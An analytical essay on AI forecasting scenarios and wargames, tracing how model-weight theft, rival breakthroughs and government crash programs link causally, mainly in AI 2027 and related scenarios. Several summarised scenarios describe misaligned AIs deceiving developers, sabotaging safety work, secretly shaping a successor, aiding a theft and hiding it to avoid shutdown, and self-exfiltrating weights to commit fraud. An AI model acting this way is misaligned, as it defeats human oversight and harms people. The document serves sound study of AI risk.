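# Linked shocks in AI scenario exercises: weight theft, rival breakthroughs and government crash programs

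## The three shocks and the exercises that join them

A scenario exercise is a structured attempt to work through a possible future, either by writing it as a story or by playing it out in roles. The modern wargame goes back to the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, drew up rules for what they called a *Kriegsspiel*, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Written scenarios entered strategic planning in the 1960s through thinkers such as Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used both methods to study advanced AI.

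Many of these AI exercises contain the same three shocks: someone steals or leaks a leading lab's model, a rival catches up or breaks through, and a government starts a crash program. The exercises tend to link the shocks, so that each appears to lead to the next. A story or game can show that each step makes sense given the one before, without showing that the sequence is likely.

### Weight theft and other leaks

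A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. Weight theft is the copying of this file by an outsider or a disloyal insider without the owner's consent. For example, a foreign intelligence service might break into a lab's servers and take a copy.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive mainly because the thief avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), by the estimate RAND used. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and thought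 an attacker might work it out from the weights themselves. A thief runs the model on its own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or block harmful requests.

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. A Meta language model appeared online in early 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model nearly as capable as GPT-4 had leaked.

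Labs can also leak their knowledge of how to build a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a training technique is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so there is no single file to guard. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass it on. Stolen weights give the thief a finished model straight away, whereas a stolen technique gives the thief a better way to train its own, which still takes chips, data and time.

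RAND sorts the defences of weights into five security levels, according to the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers who make a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
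| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers, including many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states |

SL5 is cautiously defined as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out the first version of a standard for this level. Labs now have a specification to build towards, which is some way short of having built such a system.

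The experts RAND interviewed agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Any exercise in which a state steals a model has to assume something about which view is right, and that assumption usually goes unstated.

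### Rival breakthroughs and the progress multiplier

A rival breakthrough is a sudden gain by a competing lab or country that erases most of the leader's lead or puts the rival ahead. For example, a lab that trails by six months might find a much cheaper training method and catch up within weeks. A slow, steady narrowing of the gap does not count. Weight theft can produce a rival breakthrough, but a country that steals the weights may gain very little if it has too few chips to run the model at scale.

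A stolen model's value to a competitor depends increasingly on how much the model can help with research. Forecasters measure this with the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab's algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with dated events over the next few years, gives the example of a lab that gets as much done in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, which is a multiplier of 1.5.

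*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion paper, restricts the measure to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI, so a lab does not raise its multiplier simply by buying more chips. The measure is also relative to the speed that humans alone would manage at that point, so a multiplier of 100 means a hundred times that speed. If the remaining ideas are running out, the lab may only reach the end of them sooner.

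In one year, a lab with a multiplier of 1.5 does eighteen months' worth of algorithmic work, while a rival without AI help does twelve. The gap widens by six months every year unless the rival gets hold of the model that provides the speedup, which is why the multiplier matters for theft. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing the leading American model of early 2026 would let China do its research nearly 50% faster.

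Real labs have now passed that figure, if a recent estimate is right. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, judged that Claude's developer, Anthropic, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The estimate is for overall progress, so it isn't quite the same quantity as the multiplier in the story, and METR's range is wide.

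### Crash programs

A crash program is a government effort to develop a technology as fast as possible, with exceptional money, powers or secrecy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a clear example from a RAND exercise, in which American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. AGI usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. The large budget, the short deadline and the decision at the top of the state make this a crash program, whereas raising research grants by a fifth would not qualify.

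### Three kinds of exercise

Exercises put these shocks together in different ways, and it makes a great deal of difference who decides what happens next.

In a forecasting scenario, the writers decide what happens and offer a dated, step-by-step story as a prediction or best guess. The *AI 2027* team wrote the first period, then the one that followed from it, and so on to the end, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. Their stated goal is "predictive accuracy", though they grant that they depict one of many possible futures. They also expected the exercise to show them connections they would otherwise have missed. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave two more reasons for writing a concrete story. Readers can say which parts they think would or wouldn't happen and build from there, and a story reaches people who aren't moved by abstract arguments.

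A scenario with dates can also be checked later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These measures differ, but both concern the pace of AI progress. Neither tests whether a theft would lead to a crash program, because a forecast can get every trend right and still be wrong about how governments behave.

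In an open game the players decide what happens, within limits. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a wargame, the players' decisions affect the events and their order, and the events affect the decisions. Someone still has to work out what each move achieves. Wargamers call this adjudication and do it by judgment, by rules or with dice.

The most thoroughly documented AI example is Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran it 43 times between 2020 and 2024 and describe it in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The basic design has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among lines of AI development. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done. They may keep a move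 secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. The designers wanted to explore plausible AI futures and make players aware of catastrophic risks.

Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in these games, though no script called for it. Several players with opposing goals repeatedly chose it, which is better evidence than an author's decision to include a theft. It is still weak evidence about the real world, because the facilitators who judged whether a theft succeeded had also designed the game and written up the results, and they acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, knowingly or not.

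Games can be very useful without predicting anything. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a 1905 exercise in which Major General J. M. Grierson played through a war between Germany and France over five months. The Admiralty had planned to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34. The shortage of ships was real whether or not a war was coming, and the army reworked its plans.

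In a scripted crisis exercise, the organisers write the main events in advance and present them to the players. Wargamers call these events injects. RAND's Two Moonshots, the exercise with the $200 billion Chinese program, is scripted. Participants meet as advisers to the American president under a simulated National Security Advisor. After discussing the Chinese program, they learn that a leading American AI company says it has reached AGI and wants government support. They then debate the options and recommend a course of action.

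Rich Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness", to be achieved by working out which decisions, capabilities and plans a government would need. He counted 52 two-hour sessions over a year, across nine scenarios, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds.

These sessions give no information about how often the shocks would arrive together, because the organisers wrote them into the scenarios, but they do give some evidence of how people respond. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues report that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity leaned towards speeding up American progress or hindering China's. That is a hint that one country's crash program could set off another's, though the choice of opening may have influenced their answers. The Center for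 Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* that designers drift towards the worst case when they write a game's opening, and that players who start from a bad enough opening will reliably end in disaster.

### Independent, triggered or sharing a cause

Suppose two lamps in a living room go out on the same evening. Hofer-Szabó quotes this example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in *The Common Cause Principle*. If each bulb reached the end of its life, the failures are independent and coincided by chance. If the first bulb shorted as it died and tripped the circuit breaker, which cut off the second lamp, the first failure triggered the second. If the power went out in the whole street, the two failures share a common cause and neither caused the other.

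Someone sitting in the dark sees the same thing in all three cases. To tell them apart, you could look out of the window at the neighbours' lights, or ask whether a new bulb in the first lamp would have kept the second one lit. Reichenbach thought that when a coincidence is too improbable to be chance, we should look for a shared cause. In the stricter form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), if two events occur together more often than they would by chance and neither causes the other, they have a common cause.

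The three AI shocks can be independent, trigger one another or share a common cause. If they are independent, news that a lab has lost its weights should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of a rival breakthrough or a crash program. All three might still happen in one year, but only by coincidence. If one triggers another, a stolen model could speed up the rival's research, and the discovery of the theft could frighten a government into a crash program. A common cause would be something like a rapid rise in what AI can do, which makes weights more worth stealing, puts breakthroughs within reach of more labs and alarms governments, all in the same few months. Triggers and common causes can also operate together.

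If theft triggers the other two shocks, a lab that moves from SL3 to SL4 makes all three less likely. But if the shocks share a cause, better security prevents only the theft, and the rival breakthrough and the crash program still happen.

Plans for handling dangerous AI rely on a company being able to release a model slowly, pause development, or recall a model that turns out to be harmful. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, a pause is much harder to defend once a rival has caught up, and a government in the middle of a crash program has little patience for slow release. If these shocks arrive together instead of years apart, they can remove all three options at once, leaving no time to repair one before the next is needed.

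## The sequence in AI 2027, step by step

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, China starts its crash program before it steals anything, and the big breakthrough after the theft is American. The US government takes over American companies' datacenters in only one of the two endings, to win back ground it lost by slowing down for safety. People who summarize the scenario in a sentence tend to say instead that China steals an American lab's model, catches up, and frightens Washington into a crash program.

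AI 2027 follows two invented companies. OpenBrain is the leading American lab, three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese one. OpenBrain numbers its models, so Agent-2 follows Agent-1.

AI 2027, which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, expresses more confidence in the early part of its story than in the later part. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the writers thought events could run up to five times faster or slower than described. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with their median dates somewhat later. China's crash program is the only one of the shocks that falls in the better-grounded period, and even that depends on a decision by the General Secretary, which trends can't predict.

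### China moves first

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, from smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips it can still buy, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. The General Secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in the Party warn that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he gives in.

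The next steps closely fit the definition of a crash program. Chinese AI companies start by sharing ideas, and over the next year their best researchers merge into one collective under DeepCent. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge new datacenter and secure housing for the researchers. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

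AI 2027 attributes China's crash program to the AI race, which is driven by OpenBrain's growing use of AI to speed up its own research, and not to a theft or breakthrough. China's weaker models help less with research, so it is falling behind on algorithms, and its intelligence agencies step up their preparations to steal OpenBrain's weights. The crash program and the theft plan therefore have a common cause, which is China's worry about falling behind.

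The Chinese planners expect to get one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it.

Critics have argued that the story gives the General Secretary too little reason to change his mind. OpenBrain's advantage from AI help is only about 50% at this point, which is less than the difference between a well-run and a badly run lab, and a state bureaucracy might not notice it. China also has reasons to leave its companies alone and let them keep publishing their models, because free models reduce the profits that Western investors expect and win goodwill abroad. Defenders replied that the state would intervene lightly at first, mostly by letting companies use each other's models and methods. They conceded that China might well keep publishing models while it was behind.

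This dispute matters for the later steps because DeepCent runs the stolen model in the zone, and the zone protects DeepCent when the Americans retaliate. If the General Secretary stays unconvinced in 2026, China could still steal Agent-2 but would get much less out of it.

### The theft and the American response

By January 2027, Agent-2 is tripling the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, and only about 200 researchers, about 50 American officials, and the Chinese spies among them know what it can do.

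In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the government's AI Safety Institute. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. This fits *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, in which Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, expects AI to scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism.

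AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone raises the idea of nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he settles for adding security requirements to the company's defence contract.

The requirements come too late to prevent a theft. The Chinese leadership recognises Agent-2's value and orders its spies and hackers to steal it, and they copy the weights with inside help. One of OpenBrain's monitoring systems flags an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House.

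The briefing and the theft happen in the same month, but neither causes the other. Beijing has had spies inside OpenBrain for years and doesn't need an American briefing to learn about Agent-2. Both events happen because the model has become good enough to matter to governments, so this is again a common cause. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 at about the same time, a detail most retellings leave out, and it supports this reading because neither state needs the other's example. Russia fails because it has waited too long to get its people into the right places. The nearest thing to a coincidence is that the new security rules arrive just too late to help, and AI 2027 gives no reason why they couldn't have arrived in time.

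In AI 2027, the White House responds to the theft by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because 40% of China's AI computing power is now in the zone, cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

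The government responds to the theft with tighter security and sabotage, not a crash program. Nationalisation had been proposed to the President before the theft, and he doesn't return to it afterwards.

### The breakthrough belongs to the leader

In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two large algorithmic advances. One lets a model reason in its own internal numbers instead of in written text. The other is a more efficient way to train a model on the results of its own longest and most careful efforts. These advances lead to Agent-3, which codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Its overall algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments need chips and choosing good experiments takes more than coding skill.

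OpenBrain would have made its March breakthrough even if no one had stolen Agent-2. Agent-2 is worth stealing because it is good at AI research, and that same ability leads to the breakthrough. The two events therefore share a cause, and the scenario would still make sense if neither had affected the other.

China's gain from the theft is harder to classify. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a companion paper by one of the scenario's writers, gives progress multipliers for both companies at four points around and after the theft. The last column shows their ratio.

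| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 times |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 times |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 times |

The theft occurs between the top two rows of the table. DeepCent's multiplier jumps from 1.5 to 4, after earlier gains of only tenths. OpenBrain's multiplier also rises, so the ratio between the two hardly changes at first, but it doubles by August.

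In AI 2027, China closes most of the gap in calendar time but falls further behind in research. DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, which is enough to count as a rival breakthrough. DeepCent's research multiplier of 10 in August is the one OpenBrain had in June. In the two months between, OpenBrain worked at 10 to 25 times the human pace, so it did 20 to 50 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research. The six-month gap in 2026, when the multiplier was about 1.5, was worth about nine months of such research, so the amount of work China needs to catch up on has at least doubled.

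After six months of work on the stolen model, DeepCent is still moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mostly because the theft gave China a better AI researcher but no more chips to run it on. DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. American companies together have 70%.

By August the White House is alarmed. Officials can now see that AI does most of the research at OpenBrain, while an earlier doubling or tripling of its pace had been easy to dismiss. They tighten chip export controls and wiretap OpenBrain's staff, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They also draw up plans in case the lead over China comes under threat. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could take the datacenters of OpenBrain's domestic competitors and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world computing power from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon prepares a plan for physical attacks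 on Chinese datacenters, to be used as a last resort. A smaller group plans for an AI that escapes control, and diplomats sketch an arms control treaty.

AI 2027 attributes all this mainly to the pace of progress. The theft plays some part, because it has sharpened the sense of a race and officials believe they must keep going or lose catastrophically to China. But the alarm comes in August, when the speed-up becomes impossible to ignore, not in February, when the theft happens. The link is therefore mainly a common cause, with the theft as a weaker trigger.

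Chinese leaders draw similar conclusions with more urgency. The doves want to try again to steal the weights, and the hawks want action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success.

### The leak in October

In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which makes the company's algorithmic research about 50 times faster. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developers did not intend. Researchers collect signs that it is undermining their safety work and write a memo. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until they understand more. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so they keep using it.

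In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns that the model exists and that researchers distrust it. This is the second leak in the story. In the first, in February, a foreign state secretly copies a model file and gains the ability to run it. The October leak gives nobody outside OpenBrain any new capability.

The theft and the memo also have different political effects. After the theft, officials tighten security at OpenBrain and attack its rival. The memo leads Congress to issue subpoenas and European leaders to demand a pause. To show that someone is in charge, the administration sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives to manage OpenBrain jointly. The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

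The leak triggers tighter government control, but White House officials were already nervous before the article and had begun to worry that OpenBrain was too powerful. AI 2027 lists misalignment, private power and job losses as the motives for it, but not China. The February events don't lead to the whistleblower either, except in the loose sense that the whole year is moving too fast for anyone to be careful.

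If the theft had failed, China would still have its crash program, OpenBrain would still have its March breakthrough, and the August alarm would probably come at about the same time. A whistleblower could still go to the newspapers. The retaliation and the February moves around Taiwan would not happen, and DeepCent would probably be more than two months behind OpenBrain. That two-month gap is the argument against stopping Agent-4. In September OpenBrain's leaders decline to pause because China is close, and in October their allies repeat the point to the committee. If DeepCent were six months behind, a pause of a few weeks would look far less dangerous. The theft affects the plot most by using up time that OpenBrain could have spent on safety.

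### The government in the two endings

*AI 2027* splits at the Oversight Committee's decision on Agent-4, which goes six to four in both endings, in opposite directions.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In November China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The President rejects the offer on OpenBrain's advice.

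After that, the government is mainly a customer. Officials consult Agent-5 for hours a day, and in 2028 the military integrates it into its systems after Agent-5 warns of terrifying new Chinese weapons. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Each country creates special economic zones where AIs run robot factories and the government waives the usual rules, so each buildup helps to justify the other. The two countries eventually agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, but it shares the old AIs' goals and none of the humans'. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

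This ending has a crash program in robots and weapons by 2028. But the US government never seizes the datacenters it considered taking in August, because it thinks it is winning.

In the slowdown ending, public pressure and fear of misalignment push the vote the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, confirms that Agent-4 has been deceiving its developers, and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can check, but it speeds up research by only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain spends October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, and DeepCent is catching up fast.

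The President uses the Defense Production Act only at this point. The government closes the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The competitors' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project, and their cooperation makes the consolidation legally and politically possible. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

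This is the takeover that the usual summary refers to. The government acts because the lead has shrunk and it wants to regain it. The lead shrank because the Americans chose to slow down, which they did because a memo reached the press. A rival breakthrough plays no part, and the theft contributes only by having already made the lead so short.

By December 2027 the two sides have models of similar ability, but OpenBrain has five times the computing power. By February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. The President chooses to try to win outright rather than make a deal, but the AIs on both sides negotiate a treaty in July. The American model by then, Safer-4, is loyal to the Americans, while the Chinese model betrays its own government, which falls to a bloodless coup around 2030.

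The writers began with AI 2027's race ending, which follows what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show what they thought was the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The American seizure of datacenters appears only in the slowdown ending, so it is not part of the path they found most plausible.

### What the Security Forecast adds

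Dean uses RAND's security levels to give each lab two scores, one for weights and one for algorithmic secrets. A lab reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking its best model within two months. OpenBrain is at level 2 at the end of 2025, level 3 a year later, level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 only in December. Under these assumptions, OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs when China strikes in February 2027 but is two levels short of keeping out a determined major power, so the theft depends only on China deciding to carry it out.

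Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with access to important secrets are spies, a figure based roughly on the rate among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. The share rises to 1% at the end of 2026, or 20 people out of 2,000. Security clearances and automation then reduce the number of people with access, leaving one spy among 200 people in August 2027.

Dean estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less data than stealing weights, but the sizes given with that estimate, one kilobyte and two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. By either figure, OpenBrain can't rely on noticing a large transfer to detect stolen secrets.

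The strongest outside support for the theft is a poll at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of 27 respondents, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. The question also covered about five years, while the plot needs a theft in February 2027, before OpenBrain has better defences. The poll didn't measure how likely a theft would be in that month.

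In the story, the American government learns of the theft almost at once, which is a weaker step in the sequence. A second poll, with ten participants in January 2025, put the chance that the government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month at 46.9%. Dean raised this slightly, reasoning that officials would be paying more attention in a world where AI was moving so fast, and assumed that they would find out.

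Everything Washington does about the theft depends on someone noticing it. If nobody does, DeepCent still gets Agent-2, but there is no retaliation and no military staff at OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's security improves only as fast as the company wants it to. The link from theft to government response is the clearest trigger in the scenario, but the poll's participants gave roughly even odds that its first step, detection, would happen. They also gave only a 32.8% chance that the government, having learned of such a theft, would urgently push security up to level 5 within six months. Dean stayed closer to the participants on this point and allowed a year.

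The team wrote the scenario and its companion papers side by side over many months, rather than deriving the plot from the security forecast. The forecast confirmed their view that a theft was likely and shaped some decisions, such as how the cyberattacks would go, but changed little else. Dean also took a good deal from the scenario, including the Chinese centralisation of mid-2026 and the very fast AI progress of 2027. This is a reasonable way to keep a long story consistent, but the forecast can't count as independent evidence for the sequence because it assumes part of it.

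### Why only one theft?

China steals Agent-2 but never steals another model, although Agent-3 and Agent-4 are far more valuable. AI 2027 attributes this to OpenBrain restricting the flow of data out of its datacenters. By May, another theft would take more than three months, and American intelligence agencies are confident that they would at least detect a bigger operation in advance.

Some readers thought this was arbitrary and a bit naive. In the story, China has enormous resources, years of experience inside OpenBrain and every reason to try again. It might not even need the weights, since a competitor can learn a lot by training its own model on a better model's answers.

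In its reply, the team conceded that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and said that the choice had been a toss-up during the writing. One consideration was that OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower. The other was that China would gain less from a second theft because it was only two or three months behind during 2027.

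The point about time is the stronger of the two. An operation that begins in May delivers Agent-3 in August at the earliest, and OpenBrain has Agent-4 in September, so China would have the best model in the world for perhaps a month. The point about the small benefit does not fit well with the August scene, in which Chinese officials discuss another theft because they are falling behind. By then, a two-month gap was equivalent to 20 to 50 months of ordinary research. The shortage of chips limits the benefit, and it would have held DeepCent back with Agent-3 as it did with Agent-2.

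A commenter who had reviewed the scenario before publication disagreed, guessing that China would probably have stolen the full weights a second time. Models were getting smaller, which made limits on outgoing data less of an obstacle. But OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good, so the disagreement is only about whether China gets one of them or two.

The number of thefts makes little difference for most of the plot, but it matters in October. If DeepCent had Agent-3 or Agent-4 by then, supporters of the race could argue that China was level, or nearly so, and only three members might have voted to stop instead of four. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain would have no lead to use up when it began to pull back.

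The team was also unsure about sabotage. It assumed that attack and defence would roughly cancel out on both sides. In the forecast, American attacks slow DeepCent by only 3% in April 2027 and 10% in August, but by 40% in December, while Chinese attacks never slow OpenBrain by more than 5%. If attackers turned out to have a lasting advantage, the two countries could hold each other's projects back for much longer, which the team thought could change the story quite a bit.

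## Other written scenarios that keep, reorder or drop the sequence

The usual one-sentence summary of *AI 2027* is inaccurate, but it fits a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from *AI 2027* and changes two of its main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. Agent-4, the misaligned model that OpenBrain simply switches off in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, also resists.

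### The usual order, with three American leaders

China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, as before, and the White House again adds military and intelligence staff to the security teams, this time at all three companies. The companies accept the extra security but don't slow down, because any company that did would lose to the other two.

The second theft comes in October. Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, expects the company to shut it down, so it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and covers the tracks. DeepCent's own model studies the stolen copy and soon becomes nearly as capable. In the same month, American tests indicate that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to stop running it. By November the United States is behind China for the first time. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's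 computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy.

All three shocks occur here in the familiar order, and each helps to cause the next. Washington never learns of the October theft, but it reacts when American intelligence notices the sudden improvement in DeepCent's model. In *AI 2027* the government's response depends on someone detecting the theft, whereas in the newer story an undetected theft can still set off a crash program once its results show. The American shutdown also helps China take the lead. If OpenBrain had kept running Agent-4, China would have drawn roughly level.

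The second theft comes from the model's resistance and has little to do with the number of companies. The extra companies matter more in November, when the government has a second lab to build its program around. The scenario changes both assumptions at once, along with smaller ones such as a more competent American government, so a comparison with *AI 2027* can't show exactly which change caused which difference.

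Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already linked theft to a government program in the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could take them almost at will, and that no start-up could hold off a determined state on its own. Only the government could provide that security, so it would have to take charge, and he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In this account, the threat of theft can trigger the program without an actual theft, as long as officials believe one will happen. He also expected the models' growing power to alarm Washington by itself, a common cause that operates alongside the threat of theft.

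### Orders that run the other way

*The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. In one, Arms race, the crash program comes before the weight theft. The leading American company shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown security flaws in widely used software. The President fears that China will pull ahead and secretly brings the three leading labs into a government project, known to about 200 people. China soon finds out, merges its AI companies into a state consortium and plans a research zone near the Three Gorges Dam. It then decides to steal American weights as a shortcut to better algorithms. The theft succeeds in 2027 with an insider's help, and by June China has fully caught up.

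Each step triggers the next, but the order is an American crash program, a Chinese crash program, the theft and then the catch-up. If events went this way, better security at the labs could prevent the theft and slow the catch-up, but both crash programs would already be under way. The theft also has a smaller political effect than in other stories. Washington keeps it quiet, tightens export controls and hacks Chinese infrastructure, but the theft can't prompt an American crash program because one already exists.

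*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It works through four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, and both have it. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first, so the theft would follow the rival breakthrough. Stokes also wants an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but is unsure how hard China is trying. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. That counts against scenarios in which China's leaders commit everything to AGI by a particular year.

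In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a crash program would probably fail because rivals would sabotage it. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, the others can hack its training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its datacenters, so no state should expect to get away with a runaway lead. In this account, a crash program makes a breakthrough less likely.

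How well this works depends on how much sabotage can achieve, and the scenarios differ on this. In Arms race, an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's project and delays it by a month. China's attack on power grids near American datacenters does little, because the datacenters have backup generators. Sabotage matters more in the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, where Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China hint at nuclear war, and the United States agrees to halt AI development. The threats are hard to dismiss partly because misaligned AIs, which fear retaliation less than human leaders do, are behind many of them.

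### Catching up without a theft

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contains no weight theft and no crash program to build AI. It describes two futures that differ in American policy. In the first, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from using the outputs of American models to copy them, and the American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese labs stay a few months behind using smuggled chips, datacenters in other countries and continued copying, while Beijing pushes AI into the economy and the military.

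China's gain in the second future is too gradual to count as a rival breakthrough. One decision in Washington is the common cause of everything that follows. Anthropic competes with these Chinese labs and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends. Chinese chipmaking stays weak in both futures, which leaves out the possibility that China catches up in a way American policy can't prevent.

The other four scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations separate the shocks further. In one ending of Plateau, a scenario in which AI progress has stalled, a company makes a breakthrough and its rivals hire away its researchers. Another firm matches the breakthrough four months later, without a break-in or a race between governments.

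In Diplomacy, a commercial AI agent called Nova copies its own weights to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and stolen cryptocurrency, before its developer and US Cyber Command shut it down. The President calls for a pause in new releases, and governments hold a safety summit. In one ending, a country outside the resulting treaty later tries to steal weights but fails, though two researchers give up algorithmic secrets under blackmail. The treaty countries suspend new licences and tighten security.

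A loss of weights therefore leads to cooperation in Diplomacy and to retaliation in Arms race. The outcome depends on relations between Washington and Beijing at the time, so an estimate of a theft's effects has to start with those relations.

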